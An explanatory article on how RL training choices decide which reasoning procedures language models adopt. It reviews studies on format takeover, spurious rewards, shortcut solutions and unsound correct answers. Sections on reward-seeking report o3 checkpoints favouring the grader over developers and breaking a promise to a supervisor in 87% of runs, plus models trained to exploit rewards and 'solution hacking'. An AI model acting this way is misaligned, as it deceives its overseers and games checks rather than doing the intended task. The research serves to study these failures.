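Discounting the reward for each token generated makes it depend on the length of the path, so it is no longer outcome-only. With a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.999$, a right answer is worth 0.82 after 200 tokens and 0.14 after 2,000. If a model can either recall an answer in 200 tokens or derive it in 2,000, training favors recall, even if both methods are always right. Setting $\gamma = 1$ removes the effect.

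Length normalization has a less obvious effect. A common form of GRPO divides each response's contribution to the update by its token count $T$, so that long responses don't dominate the batch. Each token is then weighted by $A/T$ instead of the response's full advantage $A$. In the earlier example, where four of sixteen responses are right, $A$ is +1.73 for a right response and −0.58 for a wrong one.

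| Response | Push per token at 200 tokens | Push per token at 2,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Right | +0.0087 | +0.0009 |
| Wrong | −0.0029 | −0.0003 |

When training divides each response's update by its length, each token in a response ten times as long as another gets a tenth of the update, whether the responses are right or wrong. The model often commits to a procedure in its first few tokens, so the length of the whole response affects how strongly training reinforces or discourages that procedure. Short procedures therefore become more likely faster when they work, and long ones become less likely more slowly when they fail. As a result, a model that keeps failing on hard questions can drift toward long wrong answers. Dividing every response's update by the same constant avoids both effects.

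GRPO's division by the standard deviation adds another weighting, this time between questions. When half of sixteen responses are right, each right one has an advantage of 1. When only one is right, its advantage is about 3.9. A procedure that occasionally cracks hard questions gets more credit per success than one that succeeds where most attempts succeed, which may help derivation against recall if recall works mainly on familiar questions. (Clipping, which limits how far a single update can change the probability of a token, can introduce a bias of its own.)

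None of these terms specifies how to solve a problem, but they still affect which solution the model learns. Two training runs with the same reward but different normalization therefore favor different paths.

### Varied training and general habits

The examples so far involve one family of problems, but developers train large models on many kinds of task at once. If a habit works in all of them, each kind of task reinforces it.

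In December 2026, Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research published a framework for this wider setting, called Trait Selection Decomposition. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) presents it as a way to measure the training pressures that make a trait more or less common, which have mostly been discussed qualitatively. The researchers tested it on several training pipelines and models. It predicts that more varied training, at a fixed amount of compute, favors strategies that work across environments, such as reward seeking, in which a model works out what its grader will score highly and does that, whatever the task is.

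Variety might have this effect because it limits how often a trick that works in only one environment can be reinforced. Suppose a developer runs 1,000 training updates. If all of them use one environment, such a trick can be reinforced as often as a general habit. If the developer splits them evenly across ten environments, each trick can be reinforced in at most 100 updates, while a habit that works in all ten can still be reinforced in all 1,000.

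*Physics of RL* develops a similar hypothesis in a toy model, where reward-seeking can start out very rare and still dominate after training if the training is diverse enough. The boundary between where it dominates and where it doesn't is close to a straight line when starting probability and diversity are both on logarithmic scales. This means that if the starting probability is cut by a given percentage, diversity must rise by a roughly constant percentage for reward-seeking to still dominate. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* likewise suggests that training may favor widely applicable patterns of thought because it reinforces them in more circumstances.

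The counting argument works only if an update in one environment carries over to the others, as the commenter on *Physics of RL* also notes. If a model learns to consult the grader's preferences in coding tasks but not in mathematics, its reward-seeking is just another habit specific to coding. How far such habits transfer has to be tested empirically, because a toy model can only assume the answer. Other habits, such as reading the instructions carefully and checking one's work, are also useful in most environments, and by the same argument varied training should strengthen them too.

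Direct evidence on reward-seeking is mixed. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a single training run and taught each that its grader rewarded one behavior while its users or developers wanted another. Later versions more often chose the behavior the grader rewarded. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried the same method on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after RLVR, and found no such effect. Both studies compare earlier and later stages of training, so they bear on whether more training increases reward-seeking. Testing the prediction about variety would require runs with the same amount of compute but different numbers of environments.

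## Experiments in which one procedure took over

These predictions are hard to test on an ordinary language model. Developers rarely publish a model's training text, so outsiders can't tell which procedures it started with. In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by training small models from scratch on mathematical text they had chosen.

### Three formats, one survivor

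Zhao and colleagues trained models with 150 million or 1 billion parameters on general mathematical documents and on worked solutions from up to three collections, each with a recognizable format. TinyGSM contains Python programs written by GPT-3.5. OpenMathInstruct1 also contains code, but from another model and in a different format. OpenMathInstruct2 contains solutions in ordinary English. They then applied reinforcement learning on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else. Most runs used proximal policy optimization (PPO), an older relative of GRPO.

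A 150-million-parameter model pretrained on all three collections was writing almost only TinyGSM-style programs before it finished its first pass through the training questions. Its accuracy improved most during the same period. By the end of training, however, the share of problems it could solve at least once in 64 attempts had fallen slightly, as one would expect if the model had occasionally used the other formats to solve problems that it couldn't solve with TinyGSM-style programs.

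Neither popularity nor accuracy at the start reliably predicted the winner.

| Model and solutions it had read | Format that took over | Most common at the start? | Most accurate at the start? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150M: TinyGSM, four copies of OpenMathInstruct1 | TinyGSM | No (28% against 62%) | Yes |
| 150M: TinyGSM, eight copies of OpenMathInstruct1 | OpenMathInstruct1 | Yes | No |
| 1B: all three collections | English | No | No |

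The result of the run with four copies is consistent with selection by success rate. If TinyGSM-style solutions were right twice as often as those in the rival format, for example, each round of selection would double the ratio of the first to the second, from 0.45 to 0.9 to 1.8, and TinyGSM-style solutions would be in the majority after two rounds.

With eight copies, the OpenMathInstruct1 format took over instead, although TinyGSM was still the more accurate format. The model ended up less accurate than the four-copy model and got worse again near the end of training. Zhao and colleagues call this a failure mode of reinforcement learning. Gradient ascent favors common procedures, which could produce such a result, but the four-copy run started with a similar mix of formats and went the other way. Perhaps the extra copies made the model improve faster at the OpenMathInstruct1 format.

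Something similar may explain why the larger model settled on English, even though it had used English least and TinyGSM had been more accurate. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a larger model has more capacity to answer correctly in natural language, while a smaller one depends on simple, predictable code. If so, the result depended on how good the model could become at a format rather than how good it was at the start. The larger model did finish with higher accuracy than the smaller one trained on the same text.

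Raising the weight of the KL penalty from 0.001 to 0.01 preserved some English solutions in the 150-million-parameter model, though TinyGSM still dominated. Accuracy on a single attempt was about the same, and the success rate over 64 attempts no longer fell.

The result also depended on the training algorithm. GRPO converged on one format too, but less smoothly than PPO. Expert iteration, which samples 64 solutions per problem and fine-tunes the model on the correct ones, produced only a mild shift in format and lower accuracy than PPO. Zhao and colleagues think the shift was mild because each round of fine-tuning started again from the original model, which would keep the effects of selection from compounding.

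Some of the features that converged can't have affected the answers. A model trained only on TinyGSM at first used both single and double quotation marks around the descriptions in its programs, and reinforcement learning moved it toward one kind, although Python treats the two alike. This could be random drift, or the favored mark may have tended to appear in solutions that were better for other reasons.

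By contrast, an outcome-only reward left DeepSeek-R1-Zero reasoning sometimes in one language and sometimes in a mixture of English and Chinese. If the two had led to right answers exactly as often, an ideal training algorithm could have removed the mixing without lowering performance. When DeepSeek added a reward for consistent language, performance fell slightly, which suggests either that mixing sometimes helped the model reach right answers or that the additional reward made training less efficient.

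### Rewards that carry no information

*Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested a reward that, unlike the one in *Echo Chamber*, did not depend on the answer. It trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialized for mathematics, with GRPO and set the reward for each response by a virtual coin flip. Accuracy on MATH-500, a test of 500 mathematics problems, rose by 21.4 percentage points from 49.4%. Rewarding correct answers raised it by 29.1 points, and rewarding answers that matched a chosen *wrong* answer raised it by 24.1.

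During this training, the model made much more use of what Shao and colleagues call *code reasoning*, in which it writes a Python program and then writes the program's output itself, with no interpreter to run the code. Before training, 65% of its responses used code reasoning, and 61% of those were right, compared with 28% of the rest. Random rewards eventually raised the share of responses that used code reasoning to 95.6%.

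The switch to code explains part of the improvement. If accuracy with and without code had stayed the same, using code in 95.6% of responses would have raised the model's overall accuracy to 59.5%, a gain of about 10 points. Forcing every response to begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised accuracy by 15 points without any training. But when Shao and colleagues withheld the reward from any response containing the word "python", training on wrong answers improved MATH-500 accuracy as much as before. They suspect that training also made other useful behaviors more common, such as avoiding repetition.

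True rewards eventually reduced the model's use of code, whereas random rewards increased it. With true rewards, code use rose sharply at first, then declined as the model got better at reasoning in prose. After 150 steps, the model used code on 237 of the 500 test problems, down from 325 before training, and its overall accuracy was 78.2%. The model trained with random rewards used code on 410 problems, and its overall accuracy was 65.0%.

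Before training, Qwen2.5-7B, a general-purpose relative, used code 92% of the time. Its answers were correct 40% of the time when it used code and 62% when it used prose. Training with true rewards moved it toward prose. As with TinyGSM, a less common but more accurate method displaced the usual one. Random rewards generally failed to help models from the Llama and OLMo families.

### How clipping can favor common habits

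With random rewards, most of the rewarded responses contain code, but so do most of the unrewarded ones. GRPO measures each reward against the group's average, so the unrewarded responses get negative advantages, and on average the two effects cancel. The amount of code among the rewarded responses therefore doesn't explain why random rewards favor code.

Shao and colleagues trace the asymmetry to *clipping*, which limits how far training can move a token's probability in response to one batch. GRPO collects a batch of responses and may then update the model several times on it. Let $r_t$ be a token's current probability divided by its probability when the model wrote it. The token's contribution to the objective is

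$$\min\big(r_t A,\; \text{clip}(r_t,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\, A\big),$$

where $A$ is the advantage and the clip function replaces any value outside the range with the nearest limit. Take $\varepsilon = 0.2$. Once a token's ratio exceeds 1.2, a positive advantage no longer pushes it up, but a negative one still pushes it down. Once the ratio falls below 0.8, a negative advantage no longer pushes it down, but a positive one still pushes it up.

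The slides for *Spurious Rewards* illustrate the consequence with a token whose original probability is 0.85. Its upper limit would be 0.85 × 1.2 = 1.02, which no probability can reach, so the limit never applies. A token that starts at 0.10 reaches its upper limit at 0.12. The table below compares the two tokens when the advantage is equally likely to be +1 or −1. The pushes are gradients with respect to the token's log-probability.

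| Original probability | Current probability | Ratio | Push if $A=+1$ | Push if $A=-1$ | Average push |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 0.95 | 1.12 | +1.12 | −1.12 | 0 |
| 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.71 | +0.71 | 0 | +0.35 |
| 0.10 | 0.13 | 1.30 | 0 | −1.30 | −0.65 |
| 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.70 | +0.70 | 0 | +0.35 |

When the rare token's probability drifts too far in either direction, clipping leaves a net push back, but the common token gets this push only when its probability has drifted down. Random updates can therefore raise the common token's probability without any correction, so common tokens tend to become more common. If the model usually starts a solution by writing code, this tends to make it do so more often.

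The bias requires more than one update per batch, because every ratio is exactly 1 at the first update. To test for the bias, Shao and colleagues either switched clipping off or made only one update per batch, and code use no longer rose in the same way. Accuracy without clipping varied unpredictably between runs. The original June 2025 version of the paper left the exact mechanism to future work. In the February 2026 revision, they present clipping bias as the explanation and write that the gains from random rewards don't reflect genuine improvements in capability.

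### The dispute over the random-reward gains

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, repeated the experiment and reached the opposite conclusion about clipping. In their runs, Qwen2.5-Math-7B often improved with clipping disabled and sometimes got worse with it enabled. Clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens, and they calculated that the unclipped part of the training signal was at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping.

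That calculation is weaker evidence than the runs. It compares average sizes and ignores direction, and with random rewards the unclipped signal points up as often as down. This noise grows with the square root of the number of samples, while a consistent push grows in proportion to the number of samples, so a push one seventeenth the size of the noise would match it after about 17², or 289, independent samples. The conflicting runs are harder to dismiss, but the two groups took their prompts from different sources, and this model is unusually sensitive to prompts. According to the slides, a prompt of meaningless placeholder text raised its MATH-500 score by 19.4 points.

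Another candidate explanation is lower *entropy*, where the model concentrates its probability on fewer responses. Making a model more confident can by itself improve accuracy if the answers it gives most often are usually right. Chen and colleagues found that clipping lowered entropy under random rewards. Without clipping, entropy rose, but accuracy could still improve. When they trained the same model on harder competition problems with clipping, accuracy fluctuated without much improvement. Lower entropy is therefore neither necessary for the gains nor enough to produce them.

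Chen and colleagues propose that strong models lose less from random rewards. If $n$ of $G$ responses are correct, the correct ones receive on average $n(G-n)/G$ less total advantage from random rewards than from true rewards. With 16 responses, the loss is 4 when 8 are correct and 1.75 when 14 are. This may explain why stronger models train more steadily, but not why their accuracy rises, because the expected advantage of a correct response under random rewards is zero however strong the model is.

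*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes the gains to contaminated data, arguing that Qwen2.5-Math had probably seen many of the test problems in training and that reinforcement learning made it more likely to reproduce what it remembered. Some of Shao and colleagues' observations fit this. The model stopped using code when they retold familiar problems with a different story, but it stayed accurate when they changed the numbers, which suggests it was not simply recalling answers. On AIME 2025, a competition held after the model's training data ended, training with rewards other than the true ones changed accuracy by −0.4 to +4.5 points.

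Chen and colleagues object that a Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs also improved under random rewards, while a smaller Qwen-Math model, possibly contaminated too, did not improve as much. The smaller model's result shows that contamination isn't enough to produce the gains. But they also report signs of contamination in both DeepSeek-R1 and the Llama model's base, so their comparison doesn't show that the gains can occur without contamination.

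The starting score is also in doubt. Graphcore Research's *Spurious Rewards*, a summary of the paper, mentions a criticism that the untrained model should have scored 64.3% rather than 49.4%. With that starting score, the gain from random rewards would shrink to about 6.5 points and the gain from true rewards to about 14.

These objections mostly concern accuracy, and the growth of code reasoning doesn't depend on the baseline score. If the memorization account is right, one procedure still took over, but that procedure was recall, perhaps written out as code. It is still unclear why a reward that carried no information led one procedure to take over, and how often that happens outside this model family.

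### Building a procedure out of parts

So far, training has mostly amplified methods the model already used. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, tested whether outcome rewards can also produce methods the starting model lacked. They trained a small model on an artificial language in which fixed rules turn letters into strings and back. For example, one rule might contract "dff" to "b". During reinforcement learning, the model had to contract a long string, step by step, to a single target letter.

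The reward checked the format of the steps and the final letter but not whether the steps obeyed the rules, so an invalid jump that ended on the right letter earned full reward. The model also had only 256 tokens to finish. On the harder problems, the ordinary one-rule-at-a-time solution didn't fit, so the model could succeed only by taking shortcuts, valid or not.

The model mostly learned valid ways to combine rules into one step. If the rules contract "ae" to "c" and "bc" to "a", for example, it can go straight from "bae" to "a". These combined steps began to spread after about 5,000 training iterations and outnumbered single-rule steps by about iteration 12,500. On the two hardest levels, the starting model solved none of the 32 test problems in 1,024 attempts at each. After reinforcement learning, it could solve problems at those levels within 16 attempts.

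This is consistent with the principle that training can reinforce only what it samples, because a complete procedure can be practically absent while its parts are common enough to reinforce. Suppose a hard problem needs three shortcuts and the model takes each with a probability of 1%. It then solves the problem once in a million attempts on average, and 1,024 attempts will almost certainly all fail. If practice on easier problems raises each probability to 50%, the model succeeds in one attempt out of eight on average, and 16 attempts have an 88% chance of including a success.

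Abdulsalam and colleagues also explain how a reward that ignores validity could favor valid steps. Suppose $n$ of $G$ attempts succeed, and a certain kind of step appears in $k^+$ of the successes and $k^-$ of the failures. Leaving out clipping and the KL penalty, GRPO changes the frequency of that step in proportion to

$$\frac{k^+}{n} - \frac{k^-}{G-n}.$$

If 4 of 16 attempts succeed, and an invalid step appears in 2 of the successes and 9 of the failures, the formula gives 0.50 − 0.75 = −0.25, so the step becomes rarer. The comparison method, rejection fine-tuning, trains only on the successful attempts and so copies the invalid step from two of them. In the experiment it improved faster at first, then stalled, and invalid shortcuts remained a large share of its new steps. The formula doesn't fully explain this difference, because imitating the four successes would also reduce the invalid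 step's frequency, from 69% of attempts to 50%. GRPO may reduce it more strongly.

The shortcuts emerged reliably only if the model had seen many contractions in a row during earlier training. A control model that had seen about as many contractions, but more scattered among other steps, rarely learned the shortcuts.

The result carried over to Qwen3-4B, a pretrained language model, on a task of simplifying logic circuits. After Abdulsalam and colleagues taught it to remove one gate at a time, it rarely solved circuits too long for that method, even in 1,024 attempts. After reinforcement learning, it solved within 16 attempts 27, 20, 6 and 4 out of 40 circuits at four increasing levels of difficulty. Every success used at least one valid combined step. On 7 of 9 test circuits, the model also correctly applied a simplification that training had neither demonstrated nor required.

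### Working out what the grader wants

Reward-seeking can be hard to detect because, as long as the grader rewards what the developers want, a reward-seeking model produces the same outputs as one that does what the developers want for its own sake. An outcome-only reward can't distinguish the two. Højmark and colleagues, whose o3 experiment was described earlier, distinguished them by changing what the model believed about the grader.

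Researchers trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles, training manuals and meeting transcripts. In one copy's documents, OpenAI's grader rewarded one style of Python code and OpenAI's leadership wanted the opposite style. The other copy's documents reversed the two styles. The documents described only what each party rewarded or wanted, never how AI models behaved, so the model had no example to imitate. If each copy wrote code in the style its grader supposedly rewarded, that would show that the model's behavior depended on its beliefs about the grader.

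The two parties must prefer different styles, because in early trials with only one party, a model that read that the grader liked a certain style might conclude that users liked it too and adopt it for their sake. The styles were neutral, such as single or double quotation marks, so that code quality would not affect the comparison.

Højmark and colleagues checked the method on three models they had trained to please a known party: users, the grader or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method identified the right party each time. On three other sets of tasks, the model trained to please users slightly favored the grader. Højmark and colleagues attribute this to weak training and to the base model's existing preference for the grader.

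They then applied the method to four checkpoints, or saved versions, from a run that trained o3 for capability without safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the preference for the grader over every other party rose between the earliest and latest checkpoints. Preferences between parties other than the grader changed much less. If later checkpoints were merely better at absorbing the documents, those preferences should have strengthened too, so that explanation is less likely. The rise was clear on some tasks and uncertain on others.

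A further test was about honesty instead of code style. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, even though it needed the tool to complete its task. The table shows the share of runs in which it broke the promise.

| Checkpoint | Believed the grader rewards finishing the task | Believed the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

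Changing the model's belief about what the grader wanted, from honesty to a finished task, multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 2 in the early checkpoint and about 68 in the late one. When the late checkpoint believed the grader wanted the task finished, it broke its promise 87% of the time, close to its rate before it had read any of the documents. When it believed the grader wanted honesty, it nearly stopped lying. In some runs the model wrote out its reasoning about what the grader would reward before making the promise and breaking it.

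Models trained to cheat on tests were also more sensitive to the grader. Redwood Research had trained a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b to exploit its rewards, and in that version the average gap in the grader's favor for one choice of code style rose from 33 to 86 percentage points. In a similarly trained version of Kimi K2.5, it rose only from 2 to 15.

### From these experiments to production models

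*Echo Chamber* can link its results to the pretraining mixture because Zhao and colleagues chose that mixture and varied it. But the winning format changed between 150 million and 1 billion parameters, so the experiment can't predict which procedure a far larger model would adopt. The o3 study examines a real developer's model, but it has no matching run with a different reward, and the checkpoints differ in everything the model learned between them. Højmark and colleagues hypothesize that outcome-based training is the main cause of the trend, though their comparison can't isolate it. The negative result on Olmo 3 is a reason not to assume that every such run has this effect. Because the o3 checkpoints had no safety training, the 87% figure isn't an estimate of how often the released model broke promises.

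Counting how often a model uses each procedure is also easier in these experiments than it would be in most production models. Zhao and colleagues could search for formatting tags, Shao and colleagues for the word "python", and Abdulsalam and colleagues could check each step against a complete list of rules. A production model may describe one method while its answer depends on another, so counting the methods it describes could miss a takeover or suggest one that didn't happen. Changing one of the model's beliefs and watching what it does avoids that problem, but the experimenter has to guess in advance which belief matters.

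Production training also covers many kinds of task, and a model can learn to use different methods for different ones. Even when the set of tasks is narrow, one method may not take over. After training on true rewards, Qwen2.5-Math-7B still used code on just under half of the test problems and prose on the rest.

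## Correct answers reached by unsound reasoning

Counting how often a model writes code shows which method it favors, but not whether its solutions are valid. In mathematics and science, a reader can check validity by going through a solution line by line. Many solutions are *unsound correct answers*, in which the final answer is right but the written reasoning doesn't establish it. A reward based only on the final answer gives these solutions full reward.

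### How a wrong solution reaches the right answer

In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) collected examples from a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that they had trained with an outcome-only reward. The model attempted each of 170 problems from four mathematics benchmarks four times, and four annotators trained in advanced mathematics read its solutions.

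In one problem, each round of a process reflects a point in the x-axis, moves it up by 2 and reflects it in the y-axis. After six rounds the point is at (−7, −1), and the task is to find where it started. One round sends $(x, y)$ to $(-x, 2-y)$, so two rounds return any point to its original position. Six rounds therefore do the same, so the point started at (−7, −1).

The model didn't notice this. It tried to undo the rounds one by one, but it counted each of the three moves in a round as a whole round. Its six moves therefore undid only two rounds, and the position it labeled the starting point was the position after round four. The answer was still right because the point alternates between two positions. With four rounds instead of six, the same method would have given the wrong answer, (−7, 3).

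This fits a category that Mang and colleagues call numerical coincidence, one of six in their taxonomy.

| Type | Example | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Neglected preconditions | Divides by x without checking that x isn't zero; x turns out to be 2 | 34 |
| Numerical coincidence | Cancels the sixes in 16/64 and gets 1/4 | 22 |
| Inductive overgeneralization | Tests n = 1, 2 and 3, then asserts the rule for every n | 21 |
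| Miracle steps | Writes the correct value after confused working, with no derivation | 21 |
| Unverified assumptions | Assumes that the triangle in question is equilateral, which happens to be true | 18 |
| Outcome irrelevance | Finds x = −5 instead of 5, but the problem asks for the absolute value | 15 |

These faults differ greatly in severity. One more line would repair the unchecked division, and some teachers wouldn't deduct a mark for it. A miracle step has no argument to repair, as when the model set up a wrong equation, solved it to get x = −827, and on the next line wrote x = 73, the correct value. Any figure for how many correct answers rest on unsound reasoning therefore depends on how strictly the graders judge the reasoning.

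### Answers available without the reasoning

A miracle step suggests that the model got the answer from somewhere other than its working. To test this, Mang and colleagues made the model answer without any reasoning and listed its 64 most probable answers. The list included the correct answer for 83% of the problems on which the model had taken miracle steps, compared with 63% of those on which it had reached the correct answer through other kinds of unsound reasoning.

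AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 64 different random guesses would include the right one only 6.4% of the time. The model evidently had some information about the answers before it started working on the problems. Mang and colleagues think memorization probably contributed, because the problems are hard for such a small model and many of the answers are expressions or functions that are difficult to guess. They describe the link as a correlation.

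Some of the lists look more like estimates than memorized answers. For a problem whose answer is 809, the candidates also included 807, 808 and 810. The model may have worked out the answer's rough size, although a search that had settled on 80 as the first two digits would also produce such neighbors. Either way, a model that goes wrong in a derivation can still earn the reward by writing down the answer it already favors.

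### Shortcuts around the intended method

In *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026) studied a related failure, which they call *solution hacking*, in newer and larger models. A solution is a hack if its answer is right but an essential step uses a shortcut, such as a numerical search, a guessed formula or a remembered answer, instead of the skill the problem tests. An unusual method doesn't count as a hack if experts would accept it.

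Testing a candidate answer can be legitimate in one solution and a hack in another. Asked to identify a thallium salt, one model recalled thallium sulfate and confirmed that it had the stated thallium content of 81% by mass. It never calculated the thallium content of thallium carbonate (87%) or thallium nitrate (77%), so it hadn't ruled them out. In a similar problem about another metal, a model derived an equation from the data before trying a candidate, then used the equation to rule out the alternatives.

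The definition also covers some solutions whose reasoning does prove the answer. In Ren and colleagues' main example, the problem asks for the six consecutive primes whose product is a given 32-digit number. The model took the sixth root, about 200,162, tested nearby odd numbers for primality, and multiplied runs of six consecutive primes until one matched. Ren and colleagues count this as a hack, partly because the model checked only that its candidate gave the right product. But a whole number has only one prime factorization, so any six primes with that product must be the right ones. An examiner would care that the search avoided the number theory the problem was meant to test, but it still proved the answer. The rate of solution hacking can therefore include some sound reasoning.

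A panel of three language models checked solutions by leading models for hacks. It flagged 2.2% of solutions to easy problems, 28.3% to competition problems, and 37.4% to problems from Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a collection of very hard questions. These percentages include shortcuts that led to wrong answers, although the definition of a hack requires a right answer. Among right answers to the competition and HLE problems, the flagged share ranged from 8.2% to 44.1% across eleven models. Removing the flagged answers changes the ranking of the six most accurate models.

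| Model | Accuracy | Share of right answers flagged | Accuracy without flagged answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 48.1% | 21.0% | 38.0% |
| Kimi-K3 | 46.9% | 11.0% | 41.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 45.7% | 23.9% | 34.8% |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 45.6% | 17.8% | 37.5% |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro-Preview | 44.0% | 8.2% | 40.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 42.0% | 21.2% | 33.1% |

Kimi-K3 overtakes GPT-5.5, and Gemini moves from fifth place to second. Gemini's rise is less certain than Kimi-K3's because Gemini was one of the three judges, and no model judged its own work. A Gemini solution therefore counted as a hack only if both other judges flagged it, while two votes out of three were enough for Kimi-K3 and GPT-5.5.

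The panel is also imprecise, agreeing with subject experts on about 75% of a labeled set of 300 solutions. It found 61% of the hacks the experts identified and flagged 17% of the solutions they considered clean. Ren and colleagues conclude that their reported rates are lower bounds. That holds for the labeled set, where experts found hacks in 35% of solutions. But if the panel had the same error rates everywhere, it would undercount hacks only where their true rate was above about 30%, and overcount them where it was lower. Its error rates clearly vary, since it flagged almost nothing on easy problems, so the true rate for a given model could be higher or lower than the reported one.

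Ren and colleagues conjecture that RLVR encourages hacking, because guessing and checking earns more reward than giving up, and an answer found by searching earns the same reward as a derived one. They didn't test this with a training experiment, but they compared successive releases on a common set of problems. Later GPT and Gemini models hacked less than earlier ones. So did Claude Opus up to version 4.7, but its rate then rose from 20% to 35% in version 4.8. Developers change many things between releases, so these trends are weak evidence of the reward's effect.

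### When a right answer is good evidence

Estimates of how often right answers rest on bad reasoning vary widely. In *Right Is Not Enough*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) had mathematics graduate students check solutions by two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, to 146 competition problems. The answer was right in 80.1% of cases, but the reasoning was sound in only 39.7%. On 31 problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, the models gave 13 right answers, none with sound reasoning.

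By contrast, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, found that the rate of right answers with invalid reasoning was "extremely low" on MATH-500. They then tested models as judges. Each model read two responses to a request, wrote a critique and chose the one it judged better. The models often made the right choice for poor reasons. The rate was 26% for Gemini-2.5-Pro, 34% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44% for a 7-billion-parameter model built for judging. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference between the two tasks to the number of possible answers. Random guessing picks the better of two responses half the time but almost never solves a mathematics problem.

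A short calculation shows how these results can all be true. Let $p$ be the share of a model's attempts that contain sound reasoning, and let $s_{\text{sound}}$ and $s_{\text{unsound}}$ be the shares of sound and unsound attempts that end in the right answer. Then the share of right answers with sound reasoning is

$$P(\text{sound} \mid \text{right}) = \frac{p\, s_{\text{sound}}}{p\, s_{\text{sound}} + (1-p)\, s_{\text{unsound}}}.$$

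In mathematics, a complete and valid derivation nearly always reaches the right answer, so $s_{\text{sound}}$ is close to 1. The table gives the result for some values of the other two quantities.

| Attempts with sound reasoning | Unsound attempts right 1% of the time | Right 10% of the time | Right 50% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 99.9% | 99% | 95% |
| 50% | 99% | 91% | 67% |
| 10% | 92% | 53% | 18% |

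Models reason soundly less often on harder problems, and unsound reasoning reaches the right answer more often when that answer is easy to guess or the model has already seen it. A right answer is therefore good evidence of sound reasoning if the model can usually solve such problems properly, or if the problem is new to it and the answer would be very hard to reach any other way. It is poor evidence when the question is difficult and has only two possible answers.

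The IMO result is an extreme case because none of the 31 attempts was sound, yet 42% reached the right answer. Blind guessing would be unlikely to do as well. The models may have been trained on these well-known problems, or they may have inferred the general answer from small cases, which is often possible in olympiad problems but does not prove the answer.

Mang and colleagues' annotators also found unsound reasoning more often on harder problems. They found it in 14% of right answers on problems from MATH-500 and in between 41% and 53% on the three harder benchmarks. Even 14% is hardly "extremely low", but the two studies tested different models and checked the reasoning differently. Mang and colleagues' annotators looked for missing conditions and other gaps, while Wang and colleagues had Gemini compare each solution with a reference. Stronger models' right answers are more often sound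 on the same problems. On 32 questions where all of the 4-billion-parameter model's right answers had been unsound, annotators found unsound reasoning in 4 of GPT-5's 29 right answers and 12 of o4-mini's 25, though o4-mini's solutions were often too brief to assess fully.

Some evidence suggests that the form of the answer affects how often solutions use shortcuts, separately from the problem's difficulty. Ren and colleagues found shortcuts in 16% of solutions on PHYBench, a hard physics benchmark, and in 42% on HLE's mathematics problems. They suggest that a formula is harder to find by trial and error than a whole number or the name of a compound, but don't claim to have shown that this causes the difference.

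### Does rewarding right answers favor sound reasoning?

Wen and colleagues, in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, support their claim that RLVR encourages sound reasoning with a theorem about GRPO. They assume that sound reasoning succeeds more often than unsound reasoning ($s_{\text{sound}} > s_{\text{unsound}}$) and that the group of responses is large. If $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the rewards, the average advantages are

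$$\mathbb{E}[A \mid \text{sound}] = \frac{(1-p)(s_{\text{sound}} - s_{\text{unsound}})}{\sigma}, \qquad \mathbb{E}[A \mid \text{unsound}] = -\frac{p\,(s_{\text{sound}} - s_{\text{unsound}})}{\sigma}.$$

Suppose 4 of 16 responses are soundly reasoned, and all 4 are right. Of the 12 unsound responses, 4 are also right. Half the responses earn the reward, so each right answer has an advantage of +1 and each wrong one −1. The sound responses average an advantage of +1 and the unsound ones −0.33. Wen and colleagues conclude that the share of sound reasoning rises steadily during training.

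Guo and colleagues' labels support the assumption that sound reasoning reaches right answers more often than unsound reasoning, at least for these two models after their training. All 58 sound solutions in their sample had right answers, compared with 59 of the 88 unsound ones (67%). In mathematics, the assumption is close to true by definition, because a derivation that ends in a wrong answer nearly always contains a mistake and so doesn't count as sound.

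The conclusion is less well supported than the assumption. Unsound responses average −0.33 because eight wrong answers score −1 and four right ones score +1. Training therefore discourages unsound reasoning when it leads to a wrong answer, but when it leads to a right one, training reinforces it as strongly as a proof.

Attempting a derivation also doesn't guarantee sound reasoning, because some attempts will contain a mistake. Suppose a model attempts a derivation 30% of the time and gets the right answer in 60% of those attempts, always by sound reasoning. It recalls the answer and invents some working 20% of the time, and is right in 90% of those cases. It guesses the other 50% of the time, and is right in 5% of those cases. If the developer repeatedly trains the model to imitate its own right answers, and each method's success rate stays the same, the results are as follows.

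| Rounds of selection | Responses with right answers | Responses with sound reasoning | Success rate of sound responses | Success rate of unsound responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 39% | 18% | 100% | 25% |
| 1 | 70% | 28% | 100% | 59% |
| 2 | 78% | 24% | 100% | 71% |
| 3 | 81% | 18% | 100% | 76% |

Sound responses always succeed more often than unsound ones, as the theorem requires, but sound reasoning becomes less common after the first round because recall succeeds more often than attempted derivation. The theorem correctly gives the average advantage of sound responses, but their share keeps rising only if the model can make them more likely without also making failed derivations more likely. It can do that if practice reduces its mistakes, in which case derivation may still prevail over recall.

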